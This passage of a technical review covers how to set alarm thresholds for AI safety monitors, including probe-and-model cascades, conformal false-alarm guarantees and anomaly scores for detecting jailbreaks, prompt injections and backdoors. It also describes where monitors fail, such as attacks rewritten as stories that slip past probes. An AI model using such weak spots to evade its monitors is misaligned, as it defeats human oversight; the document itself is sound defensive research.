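To set the thresholds from data, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every case to Gemini. They then hand cases back to the probe from both ends of the score range, starting with those that add the least error for each call saved. A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower test error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The cascade with the lowest error sent 8% of queries to Flash according to one part of the paper and about 3% according to another. Sending more queries to Flash increased the error because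 the probe was right about some cases that Flash got wrong.

The evidence is stronger for lower cost than for higher accuracy. The error bars overlap for most of the cascades. The researchers also traced the cost curve by varying the thresholds on the test data, which they argue does little harm because they varied only one parameter.

McKenzie and colleagues send the k% of cases with probe scores closest to the median to a language model, then average the two monitors' scores for those cases. This combination often matched the language model alone with a half to a third of the compute. For example, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B performed as well reading only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain as it did reading all of them. Even a 1-billion-parameter model that was worse than the probe improved the result, probably because the two made different mistakes. No combination beat the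 strongest text monitor, Llama-3.3-70B.

These results may not carry over to ordinary traffic. Half of the cases in McKenzie and colleagues' test sets were high-stakes, so the median score was close to the boundary between the classes. If one case in 10,000 is harmful, the median case is a typical harmless conversation. A narrow band around the median would then send harmless cases to the second model and leave out the cases with high scores, which most need checking. McKenzie and colleagues also measured performance by AUROC, so we can't tell from the savings how many false alarms a deployed cascade would produce.

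### Flag rates in Anthropic's cascades

Anthropic's cascades use one threshold on the probe: anything above it goes to a second model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the cost as

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f · (cost of stage 2)

where f is the share of harmless cases that stage 1 passes on. They ignore harmful cases because they assume these are a negligible share of traffic. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the second model and passes on 5% of cases, the cascade costs 5.1% as much as running the second model on everything. Their best cascades cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. They give no flag rate for real traffic and evaluate the classifiers over a range of FPRs from 0.1% to 10% on test data.

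*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a later paper, does give production figures. Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% flag rate mentioned earlier by running their final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of that traffic. Blocking everything it escalated would have caused 110 times as many refusals.

Anthropic's announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all production queries that the system would refuse, including any real attacks. The announcement also reports an 87% drop from the first system's rate of 0.38%. In the paper's comparison, the drop is about 32%, because Anthropic's reimplementation of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of production traffic. An intermediate two-stage system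 without a probe refused even less than the final system, 0.036%, but cost about eight times as much to run. Since refusals were already rare in the other versions, the final system's advantages are mainly its low cost and its resistance to attack.

### Unknown attacks and disputed weights

Critics of weighted thresholds object that the labelled attacks may not resemble future ones, and the Gemini results support this objection. The selected probe missed 9% of short attacks but 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. A miss rate measured on known attacks can therefore make the expected cost look much too low.

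The effect on T itself may be smaller. In the bell-curve example, suppose new attacks have an average score of 2 instead of 3. With T still at 2.27, the TPR falls from 77% to 39% and the total cost rises from 34,900 to about 72,200. The best T for the new attacks is 2.15, but using it would reduce the cost only to 71,700. Most of the increase occurs because the probe no longer separates the classes well, which changing T can't fix.

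The share of harmful cases is also a guess, because operators see the attacks they catch but don't know how many they miss. If an operator assumes one attack in 100,000 when the true figure is one in 10,000, the formula gives T = 3.04 instead of 2.27. The TPR falls to 49%, and the cost rises from 34,900 to about 52,600. Underestimating the cost of a miss tenfold has the same effect, because the formula depends almost entirely on the product of C_FN and p.

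Better data can improve the estimate of p, but the operator still has to judge how many refused chemists are worth one prevented attack. Kramár and colleagues also used different weights within one project. They weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts 50 times as heavily as misses in an automated search for probe designs, but only ten times as heavily in the final loss. They raised the miss weight from 1 to 5 because of the error rates the original weight produced, not because they had a new estimate of harm. An operator who chooses weights this way is choosing an operating point and then finding the weights that produce it.

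Defenders reply that choosing alpha for a percentile rule involves the same judgement implicitly. In the bell-curve example with one attack in 10,000, a 1% false-alarm budget puts T at 2.33, which would be the best threshold if a miss were about 840 times as bad as a false alarm. A 0.1% budget implies a ratio of about 85, and a 5% budget implies about 6,500. An operator who tightens the budget from 1% to 0.1% is acting, intentionally or not, as if attacks had become a tenth as harmful.

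This reply is right about what alpha means, but an operator still needs the same attack scores and guess at p to calculate the cost ratio that a budget implies.

Developers can also use a different rule at each stage of a cascade. In the two-stage system without a probe, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks from their own red-teaming, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. They could set it by the attacks it had to catch because a false alarm at that stage uses only some extra computation. A false alarm at the second stage means a refusal, so they kept the second classifier to the same limit as before, 0.1% of WildChat.

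## Setting the threshold with a statistical guarantee

A threshold set at a percentile is an estimate, and its true FPR is about as likely to be above the budget as below it. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets with about 500 benign cases each. For each data set, they chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the benign cases. Only about half of these thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the FPR over several parts of the data, did no better.

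Supporters of the guarantee view therefore accept a threshold only if it comes with a bound on its future FPR. The bound can hold on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, or with high probability for the one set the operator has.

### A bound that holds on average

Conformal prediction judges a new case by its rank among earlier ones. For a new conversation with score s, the monitor computes

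p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s)/(n + 1)

and raises an alarm if p is at most alpha. The extra 1 above and below the line counts the new conversation itself. Since a benign conversation from the same source is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks, the chance of a false alarm is at most alpha.

In the earlier example with 200 benign scores and a 1% budget, the percentile rule let two calibration cases score above T. The conformal rule allows only one, because 2/201 is just under 1% and 3/201 is about 1.5%. This raises T from 2.2 to 3.1.

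Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and others published in 2022, extends the idea to other kinds of error, provided that the error only rises or only falls as T moves. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to false alarms with the condition

(n/(n + 1)) · R(T) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ alpha

where R(T) is the share of benign calibration cases that raise an alarm at T. The second term treats the next case as if it were already a false alarm. For T = 3.1 in the example, R(T) is 0.5% and the left side is again 2/201.

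The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, which may not reassure an operator who has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company that builds its detector on one expensive data set it bought. If many companies did this, some would get unlucky data and exceed their FPR budget. With 100 calibration cases and a 10% budget, the FPR has about a 5.5% chance of exceeding 15%. With 1,600 cases and a 1% budget, it still has about a 3% chance of exceeding 1.5%.

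### A bound for one calibration set

The stronger guarantee limits the chance of drawing an unlucky set. To derive it, let q(s) be the share of all benign traffic that scores above s. If s is the score of a randomly chosen benign conversation, q(s) is below 10% a tenth of the time and below 1% a hundredth of the time. In general, q(s) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the score distribution, as long as there are no ties.

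A calibration set of m independent benign scores therefore corresponds to m uniform random numbers. The highest score gives the smallest number, and the r-th highest score, T_r, gives the r-th smallest. If the operator sets T = T_r, that number is the monitor's true FPR. The r-th smallest of m uniform numbers follows a known distribution:

q(T_r) ~ Beta(r, m − r + 1)

Its mean is r/(m + 1). The true FPR exceeds alpha only if fewer than r of the m numbers fall below alpha, and the binomial formula gives the chance of that:

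Pr(q(T_r) > alpha) = Σ C(m, j) · alpha^j · (1 − alpha)^(m − j), for j from 0 to r − 1

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from m. The operator picks the largest r for which this chance is at most delta, the accepted risk that the bound fails. With delta at 5%, this is the same as picking the largest r whose 95% upper bound on the FPR is within alpha. Tong and colleagues developed the rule for classifiers in general, counting ranks from the bottom, and Gao uses it for activation monitors. Tied scores make the bound cautious but don't break it, provided that the monitor raises an alarm only above T.

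With m = 100 and a 10% budget, the upper bound is 8.9% at r = 5 and 10.2% at r = 6, so the operator chooses r = 5 and sets T at the fifth-highest benign score. Four calibration cases score above the threshold, compared with ten under the percentile rule. The expected FPR is 5/101, about half the budget.

The table applies all three rules to the earlier set of 200 scores.

| Rule | T for a 5% budget | Chance that the FPR exceeds 5% | T for a 1% budget | Chance that the FPR exceeds 1% |
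|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 1.4 | 58% | 2.2 | 68% |
| Guarantee on average | 1.5 | 45% | 3.1 | 40% |
| Guarantee at 95% confidence | 1.9 | 3% | none | – |

The average guarantee hardly changes the threshold for a 5% budget, and the true FPR will still exceed the budget almost half the time. The 95% guarantee raises the threshold noticeably, so a harmful conversation that scores 1.7 raises an alarm under the first two rules but not under the third.

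In a separate 2021 paper, Bates, Angelopoulos and others give a general method for more complicated kinds of error. They calculate an upper confidence bound on the error at every threshold, then choose the most sensitive threshold whose bound is within the budget.

The Beta bound also assumes that the operator fixed the budget in advance. An operator who looks at the scores, tries several budgets and keeps the most attractive one needs a bound that holds for all thresholds at once, which Bates and colleagues derive. With 1,000 calibration cases, 90% confidence and the threshold at the 25th-highest score, their upper bound on the FPR is 3.8%, compared with about 3.1% for the Beta bound.

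### Exchangeable and independent cases

The average guarantee requires only that the calibration cases and the new case be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the joint distribution of their scores. This makes every rank equally likely for the new case. The high-probability guarantee also requires independence, meaning that once the shared distribution is known, knowing one case's score does not help predict another's. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but the reverse does not hold.

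Suppose a service changes its system prompt every day, and each change shifts all of that day's scores up or down. A hundred conversations from Monday and one more from Monday are exchangeable, so the average guarantee covers the extra one. They are not independent, because one high score suggests that Monday's other scores are high too. The Beta bound concerns the FPR over all benign traffic, and the 100 scores provide little more than one sample of how that traffic shifts from day to day.

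Bates and colleagues state that independence is required, as does Gao. Schirmer and colleagues describe their calibration data only as exchangeable, although one of their two rules needs more than exchangeability. The difference between exchangeability and independence matters most for AI agents, because an agent's repeated attempts at one task are not independent.

### How many benign cases a budget needs

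The strictest threshold the data can offer is the highest benign score, r = 1. Its true FPR exceeds alpha only if none of the m calibration cases falls in the top alpha of benign traffic, which has a probability of (1 − alpha)^m. Requiring this to be at most delta gives the minimum number of cases:

m ≥ log(delta)/log(1 − alpha)

| False-alarm budget | Minimum benign cases at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
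| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A quick approximation is 3/alpha. (Anyone who checks these figures against the examples that Tong and colleagues give should know that two of theirs are swapped. Their formula gives 29 cases for a 10% budget at 95% confidence and 45 for a 5% budget at 90%, while their text has them the other way round.)

The minimum sample size applies only to the benign cases set aside for calibration. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that the bound requires no particular number of training examples, although a monitor with a poorly trained score will miss more attacks.

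An operator with only the minimum number of samples gets a valid threshold, but it will probably detect fewer attacks than one set with more samples. The next table uses a 1% FPR budget. Its last column comes from the earlier bell-curve example, where a threshold with an FPR of exactly 1% would detect 75% of attacks.

| Benign cases | Cases above T, percentile rule | Cases above T, 95% guarantee | Expected FPR with the guarantee | TPR at that FPR |
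|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 2 | 0 | 0.33% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4 | 0.50% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 83 | 0.84% | 73% |

So the guarantee costs about 14 percentage points of detection at the minimum sample size, and about two with 10,000 cases.

Unnoticed attacks in the calibration set can make the monitor miss more attacks. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) analyses why conformal rules become too cautious when supposedly clean data contain outliers. With 299 calibration cases, a single mislabelled attack can determine T. The bound on false alarms still holds, but the monitor misses every attack that scores no higher than the mislabelled one.

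An operator with too few cases can also accept a weaker guarantee. The highest of 200 benign scores supports a bound on the false positive rate of 1.5% at 95% confidence, or 1% at about 87% confidence. Tong and colleagues recommend raising alpha or delta until the data suffice. Critics of abstention might also prefer this, since a service with no threshold raises no alarms. It seems a reasonable compromise if the operator reports the weaker numbers.

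### Tests on language-model outputs and emails

Two recent studies apply these guarantees to language models, but neither focuses on activation probes. Schirmer and colleagues used external verifiers, which are separate models that score an answer while the first model is still generating it. Their monitor raises an alarm at the first step where the verifier's safety estimate falls below a fixed threshold. They chose that threshold both by conformal risk control and by an upper confidence bound.

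In their main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B attempted mathematics problems, and the monitor had to flag wrong solutions. Haiku got 90% of the problems right and Mistral 26%. Over ten runs, both thresholds met their guarantees. The one set for the average caught more wrong solutions, as expected from its looser guarantee. The researchers also tested two versions of e-valuator, a more complex method that learns a separate statistical model for every step. It caught more wrong solutions than the simple thresholds but caught them later. The simple thresholds raised their correct alarms about halfway through a solution. One version of e-valuator also exceeded its budget on Mistral when that budget was 5% or 10%.

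They also tried replacing the verifier with the probabilities that Mistral assigned to its own tokens, which require no extra computation. With a false-alarm budget of about 30%, monitors using the verifier caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while those using token probabilities caught about half. The same guarantee covered both signals. The budgets in this comparison ran from 5% to 50%, so it provides little evidence about monitors whose false-alarm rate must stay below 1%.

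*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compares two thresholds for detecting phishing and spam emails at a 1% budget, one set on ordinary validation data and the other a conformal threshold set on 2,000 separate legitimate emails. The study scored emails with BERT, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, and with two older general models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which were asked for a probability. The test set had 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 unwanted ones.

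| Classifier | Distinct scores | Validation threshold: FPR, TPR | Conformal threshold: FPR, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8%, 99.6% | 0.6%, 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0%, 93.8% | 0.8%, 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5%, 88.7% | 0.1%, 56.4% |

Most of this difference probably comes from using different calibration data, so it is only weak support for the conformal rule. On the same 2,000 emails, the percentile rule would allow 20 cases above T and the conformal rule 19. That one email corresponds to about five fewer false alarms per 10,000 legitimate emails, while Bista and colleagues report 25 fewer with BERT.

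The result for Claude is harder to explain by sampling error. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, so a threshold that flags 4% of them should have flagged about 68, but the target allowed only 17. There were only 11 distinct scores, so the software may have placed the threshold on a tied score and flagged every email with that score. A percentile rule with a strict comparison would avoid this without a conformal correction.

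Ties also explain the loss of detection with GPT-4o, which had no usable threshold with an FPR between 0.1% and 1.5%. When the researchers ran the model three times with some randomness and averaged the results, the scores took 105 distinct values, compared with 33 for a single such run. The TPR of the conformal threshold rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, with an FPR of about 0.5% in both cases. Breaking ties at random raised the original TPR from 56.4% to 80.0%, but 17.2% of decisions then depended on the random draw, so the same email could get a different decision if it was checked again.

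### Tests on probes

The closest tests on internal states come from robotics and from Gao. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on robot-control models to predict when a robot was about to fail. They accepted a threshold only if the calibration data supported, at 90% confidence, both a limit on false alarms and a minimum share of failures caught in time.

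For false-alarm targets from 15% to 50%, the method abstained in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the target. In the other runs, both claims held on new episodes of familiar tasks. A conformal method that always returned a threshold met its false-alarm target in only 57% to 71% of runs. This doesn't necessarily violate its guarantee, which applies on average and so permits many individual runs to exceed the target. With so few runs, these percentages are rough, and the targets are much looser than most operators of language models would want.

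Gao applied the Beta bound to language-model probes at 95% confidence. The table shows the results for a 10% budget.

| What the probe predicts | Benign calibration cases | Rank r | Upper bound on the FPR | Realised FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a conversation is high-stakes | 69 | 3 | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| Whether the model will refuse a request | 372 | 28 | 9.9% | 8.7% |
| Whether an agent will obey an attacker's hidden instruction | 100 | 5 | 8.9% | 18.7% |

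The bound held in two of the four tests and failed by a wide margin in a third. In the fourth, on web agents, there were too few cases to set any threshold, so the monitor abstained.

### Fitting a curve to the tail

An operator with too few cases for a strict budget can extrapolate instead of abstaining. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, supplies a curve for the scores beyond some high cut-off t. Siffer and others (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, used it to set alarm thresholds automatically. For benign scores above t, the method assumes that

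Pr(S − t > x given S > t) ≈ (1 + γx/σ)^(−1/γ)

Here σ measures how spread out the scores above t are, and γ determines how heavy the tail is. If N of the n calibration scores are above t, solving for a budget alpha gives

T ≈ t + (σ/γ) · ((alpha · n/N)^(−γ) − 1)

When γ is 0, this becomes T = t + σ · ln(N/(alpha · n)).

Of the same 200 scores, ten exceed t = 1.4, by 0.745 on average. With γ = 0 and σ = 0.745, the threshold for a 0.1% budget is T = 4.3. The order-statistic rule would need 2,995 cases for this budget, so the curve provides a threshold from about a fifteenth of the data.

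However, the threshold depends heavily on γ, and an estimate of γ from ten scores has a standard error of about 0.3. With γ = 0.3 and σ adjusted to give the same average excess, T is 5.3 instead of 4.3, and the data don't clearly favour either fit.

More data above t would reduce that error, but we can't use them to check whether the same curve continues beyond the highest observed score. Suppose 0.5% of benign traffic is an unusual kind of fiction that scores around 6. A sample of 200 has a 37% chance of containing none of it. T from the fitted curve would then be 4.3 or 5.3, and the true FPR would be at least 0.5%, five times the budget.

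Gao uses only observed ranks to set thresholds for activation monitors and does not extrapolate. That seems right if the operator intends to call the threshold guaranteed. If an alarm only triggers a second check that uses few resources, a fitted threshold may still be more useful than none, as long as the operator treats it as an estimate and compares it with real traffic early.

### Changed traffic, uneven groups and lost detections

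Every guarantee in this section assumes that future benign traffic resembles the calibration set. In Gao's test of hidden instructions, 14 of 75 benign cases (19%) raised an alarm, although the bound was 8.9%. He calculates that 14 or more alarms had about a 0.2% chance of occurring if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, so the distributions almost certainly differed. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one public collection and tested it on another, the FPR also exceeded its budget, at 2.1% instead of 1%.

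They also give a bound for changed traffic, alpha + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the old and new benign distributions, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If alpha is 1% and 2% of the new traffic is of a kind that never occurred before, with the rest unchanged, ε is 2% and the bound rises from 1% to 3%. When alpha is small, even a modest change in traffic makes the bound nearly useless, and the operator rarely knows ε.

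A raw percentile fails in the same way, but the bound makes the failure easier to diagnose. If sampling error can explain an FPR of 9% but not 19%, an operator who measures 19% knows to look for a change in the traffic. The operator can then collect new benign cases or, in some circumstances, reweight the old ones. This requires someone to keep measuring the realised FPR after deployment.

A second objection is that the guarantee covers only benign traffic as a whole. If a tenth of that traffic is fiction with an FPR of 8% and the rest has an FPR of 0.2%, the overall FPR is 0.98%. This satisfies a 1% guarantee, even though the FPR for fiction is 40 times the FPR for everything else. A text-based monitor that Gao used for comparison had a similar imbalance. Its overall FPR was 2.7%, but both of its false alarms came from tasks in the messaging program Slack, where the FPR was 14%. Two alarms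 are too few to estimate a rate, but they illustrate how false alarms can be concentrated in one kind of traffic.

The operator can set a separate threshold for each group, but this takes more data. At a 1% budget, each group needs at least 299 benign cases of its own. With ten groups, an operator who wants 95% confidence that the bound holds in all of them can split delta equally among them, which raises the minimum to 528 cases per group, or 5,280 in total. The operator must also define the groups in advance, and a new kind of user may not fit any of them.

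The most direct drawback of a guaranteed threshold is lost detections, as Gao's refusal probe shows. For a 10% budget, the raw percentile threshold had a TPR of 81.3% but a realised FPR of 11.4%, while the guaranteed threshold had a TPR of 77.8% and an FPR of 8.7%. Staying within the budget lowered the TPR by 3.5 percentage points, which seems worthwhile if the budget was a real limit on reviewers' time. At a 5% budget, even the raw threshold detected only 74.8% of refusals. Gao later moved more of the data into calibration, but the probe still did not reach the 80% TPR he had required.

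## Thresholds for divergence and anomaly scores

Unlike a probe, a divergence score needs no harmful examples, because it measures how far a case lies from a reference set of benign ones. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that new attacks and new kinds of harm keep appearing. The operator still has to choose the distance at which the monitor flags a case.

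### Four ways to measure distance

| Score | Formula | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence | KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x)/q(x)) | Next tokens that the model makes likely and the reference makes unlikely |
| Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence | ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2 | Differences between the two sets of predictions in either direction |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | D² = (h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ) | Activations, or combinations of activations, that are rare in benign cases |
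| Sparse-autoencoder feature count | N = (1/n) Σₜ Σᵢ 1[a(i, t) > 0] | Many suspicious features active at once |

In the first two rows, p(x) is the probability the model assigns to x as the next token, and q(x) is the reference probability, which may come from a second model or an earlier prediction by the same one. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5). Then KL(p‖q) is 0.37, KL(q‖p) is 0.51, and the JS divergence is 0.10 in both directions.

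*SpecGuard* (2026) uses a related measure, the total variation distance, to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on. Some services speed up a large model by having a small one draft tokens, which the large model accepts or rejects. The expected acceptance rate is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models' predictions, or 60% in the two-token example. A trigger that changes the large model's output should therefore lower the acceptance rate. The proof guarantees a drop only if the trigger shifts the large model's predictions by more than twice the usual distance between the two models.

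In the Mahalanobis formula, h is the list of activations, μ is its benign average, and C is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. Suppose two uncorrelated activations have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and a new case is 0.5 above average on both. D² is then 0.5² + 5² = 25.25, nearly all from the activation that hardly varies in benign cases.

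A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any one input. In the last formula, a(i, t) is the strength of feature i at token t, and n is the number of tokens. N is therefore the average number of suspicious features active per token.

### Why hand-set constants fail

A round-number threshold T, such as 0.5 or 10, can be strict for one score and loose for another. KL divergence has no upper limit, and becomes infinite if q gives zero probability to a token that p allows. JS divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, but an analyst can't infer from that limit where benign scores lie. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) compares JS divergence with a predefined threshold to decide whether an image model has a backdoor, and warns that an uneven mix of object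 classes can raise the score without any attack.

Squared Mahalanobis distance grows with the number of dimensions, which is the number of activations in the list. If benign activations follow a bell curve, a threshold T of 23.2 flags about one in 100,000 benign cases in two dimensions, 1% in 10 dimensions, and about 87% in 32 dimensions.

The scale also changes between layers. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) computes a distance at every layer, so it first converts each distance to the number of standard deviations from that layer's benign average.

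Response length affects a score that sums contributions from many tokens. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that start with a blank response and fill it in over many steps. One of their measures sums, over all blank positions, the log-ratio of the probability of refusal words to that of compliance words. When the response length rose from 64 to 512 tokens, the total for benign prompts rose from 70 to 260 on LLaDA-8B and from 154 to 1,654 on Dream-7B. Dividing by the number of blank positions removed most of this growth, although the average still halved on LLaDA and rose by a third on Dream.

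*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports a similar problem for a detector that takes the highest score in a document. Ranking stayed accurate as documents got longer, but the FPR at a fixed threshold of 0.5 rose.

A threshold of three standard deviations above the mean is unreliable because distances are skewed. In a normal distribution, 0.13% of cases exceed this threshold. With squared distances in 10 dimensions, 0.93% do, so an operator who assumed a normal distribution would get about seven times as many false alarms as planned.

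### Theoretical and empirical cutoffs

The operator can derive T from a statistical model of benign activations or from observed distances. The usual model is Gaussian, meaning a bell curve in every direction. If the operator knows the true mean and covariance, D² in d dimensions follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, and published tables give the cutoff. In 10 dimensions, the cutoff is 23.2 for a 1% false-positive rate and 29.6 for 0.1%.

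A chi-square cutoff needs no calibration set, however small the false-positive budget. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) uses one to test whether an update has put a backdoor into a model. Clean examples are scarce in this setting because each one is a whole model update.

The cutoff's accuracy depends on how well the Gaussian model fits. Suppose a tenth of benign conversations have twice the standard deviation of the rest in every direction. Even if the analyst knows the covariance of the whole mixture exactly, a T of 23.2 flags 6.8% of benign conversations instead of the intended 1%, and almost all of the false alarms come from that tenth.

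Real activations can have such heavy tails. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the overall size of activations in image models varied much more than a Gaussian model predicts. Images with large activations got large distances whether or not they were unfamiliar. With T set to flag 5% of normal images, the distance missed 58% of unfamiliar images on one such model, compared with 31% on a model whose activations were closer to Gaussian. Rescaling every activation vector to the same length before measuring the distance consistently improved detection across 44 models, but it may not help as much on language models.

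A second problem is that the analyst has to estimate the mean and covariance. The next table shows the effect with 200 reference cases, assuming the activations are Gaussian.

| Dimensions | Chi-square cutoff for 1% | Average D², reference cases | Average D², new benign cases | New benign cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.2 | 9.95 | 10.6 | 1.9% |
| 32 | 53.5 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 8.9% |
| 100 | 135.8 | 99.5 | 204 | 97% |

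With 200 or more dimensions, the estimated covariance has no inverse, so the analyst can't compute the distance. *MMDCP* (2025) avoids this by estimating each dimension's variance and ignoring how the dimensions vary together. Another remedy is shrinkage, which blends the estimated covariance with a simpler, more stable matrix.

The reference cases score lower than new ones because each has pulled the estimated mean towards itself and widened the estimated spread in its own direction. *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019) gives the exact law for N Gaussian reference cases:

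(N/(N − 1)²) · D² ~ Beta(d/2, (N − d − 1)/2)

A Beta variable can't exceed 1, so no reference case can have a D² above (N − 1)²/N. With 20 reference cases that limit is 18.05, so none of them could reach the cutoff of 23.2 for 10 dimensions. The Beta distribution is still useful for checking the Gaussian assumption. *Model-Based Clustering with Sequential Outlier Identification using the Distribution of Mahalanobis Distances* (2025) compares this distribution with the observed distances to decide how many cases to treat as outliers.

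An empirical cutoff applies the percentile rule to observed benign distances, so it doesn't depend on the Gaussian model, but it does require cases that weren't used to estimate μ and C. In the last row of the table, a cutoff set at a percentile of the reference distances would flag nearly every new conversation. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), which looks for customers trying to copy a model through its answers, sets T at the 95th percentile of 1,000 comparisons between batches of benign queries. It then measures the FPR on the 20% of benign queries it held out.

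### Leaving one case out

Min and colleagues had only 200 clean examples, so they used the same ones for the reference set and for setting the threshold T. Their monitor takes the change in activations from each layer to the next, measures its distance from the average for clean examples, and combines these distances across layers into one Mahalanobis distance. They removed one example at a time, estimated the covariance between layers from the other 199, and scored the removed example. They then set T to the 90th percentile of the 200 scores.

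The target false positive rate was 10%, but the actual rate in tests was 12.5% to 15.7% for backdoors, 13% to 22% for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), and 13% to 19% for prompt injections (instructions hidden in the material a model is working on). The prompt injection tests used only 80 calibration examples at a time.

Min and colleagues attribute the excess to the small sample. With 200 examples, the standard error is about two percentage points, so chance could explain a rate of 12.5% but hardly one of 22%. Chance should also have put some of the rates below 10%, unless the models shared the same unrepresentative set of examples. Some bias may have remained, because Min and colleagues mention leaving examples out only when estimating the covariance between layers. If each example was still used to compute the mean and spread of the thousands of activations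 within a layer, its distance would be slightly too small.

Activation monitors work in many dimensions with few reference cases, so an empirical cutoff set on separate cases seems the better default. A chi-square cutoff is a reasonable starting point when there are only a few dimensions, provided the operator then measures the false positive rate on new benign data.

### A detector calibrated on clean images

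*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (May 2026) tests an empirical cutoff on a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. The attacks alter an image so that the model describes something else. The detector uses the feature count N, but selecting the suspicious features requires some attacked images. For each feature, the researchers multiplied its peak strength by the logarithm of one plus the number of image tokens on which it was active. They averaged this score separately over 100 attacked and 800 clean images, then kept the 256 features with the largest difference between the two averages.

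The paper sets T using only clean images, at the 98th percentile of N on 100 further images, for a target FPR of 2%. It reports precision and TPR on 100 clean and 100 attacked test images. Because the two groups are the same size, the FPR is TPR × (1 − precision)/precision, which gives the rates below. LLaVA and NIPS17 are collections of ordinary images. The last two columns compare features from one layer with features from three.

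| Features and T from | Test images | Attack method | One layer: FPR, TPR | Three layers: FPR, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | LLaVA | SSA-CWA | 2%, 99% | 2%, 100% |
| LLaVA | Medical | SSA-CWA | 41%, 92% | 13%, 97% |
| LLaVA | Medical | M-Attack | 1%, 66% | 3%, 91% |
| Medical | Medical | FOA-Attack | 2%, 84% | 5%, 92% |
| Medical | NIPS17 | FOA-Attack | 5%, 98% | 22%, 100% |

When the calibration and test images came from the same collection, the FPR was 1% to 3% with one layer and 0% to 5% with three. Both ranges are about what one would expect with 100 calibration images. The paper states that its procedure ensures an FPR of at most 2%, but this holds only for the calibration images. Bounding the FPR on new images at 2% with 95% confidence would require at least 149 calibration images.

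When the suspicious LLaVA features were selected using SSA-CWA attacks, clean medical images activated many of them, so the threshold T was too low and the single-layer detector flagged 41% of those images. When the features were selected using M-Attack, the detector flagged only 1% of the same clean images but missed a third of the attacks. The choice of attacked images therefore affected the false positive rate, even though T was set using only clean images.

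A third kind of failure occurred when the researchers selected features on one attack and tested them on another. The single-layer detector found only 35% of the new attacks on NIPS17 images, and the counts for clean and attacked images overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. Adding the other two layers raised the TPR to 99%.

### Several signals joined by "or"

Because different attacks leave different traces, some monitors raise an alarm if any of several scores is too high. If three independent signals each have an FPR of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is

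1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

If the three signals always flagged the same benign cases, the combined FPR would be 5%. If they never did, it would be 15%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the total allowed false positive rate (FPR) by the number of signals. For a total of 5%, each of three signals gets 1.67%, so every signal needs a stricter threshold than it would at 5%. The combined FPR can't exceed the sum of the individual FPRs, so the 5% limit holds however the signals are related.

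Bach and colleagues (September 2026) measured how often three signals, used together, flag benign prompts on diffusion language models. The first signal is the balance between refusal and compliance words before the model has filled in any position. The second tracks how quickly that balance shifts during generation. The third tracks how quickly the predictions as a whole move away from the initial ones, which approximates a KL divergence. With each signal's threshold set to flag 5% of benign prompts, the three together flagged about 14%. On Dream-7B, they also caught at least 78% of each type of attack.

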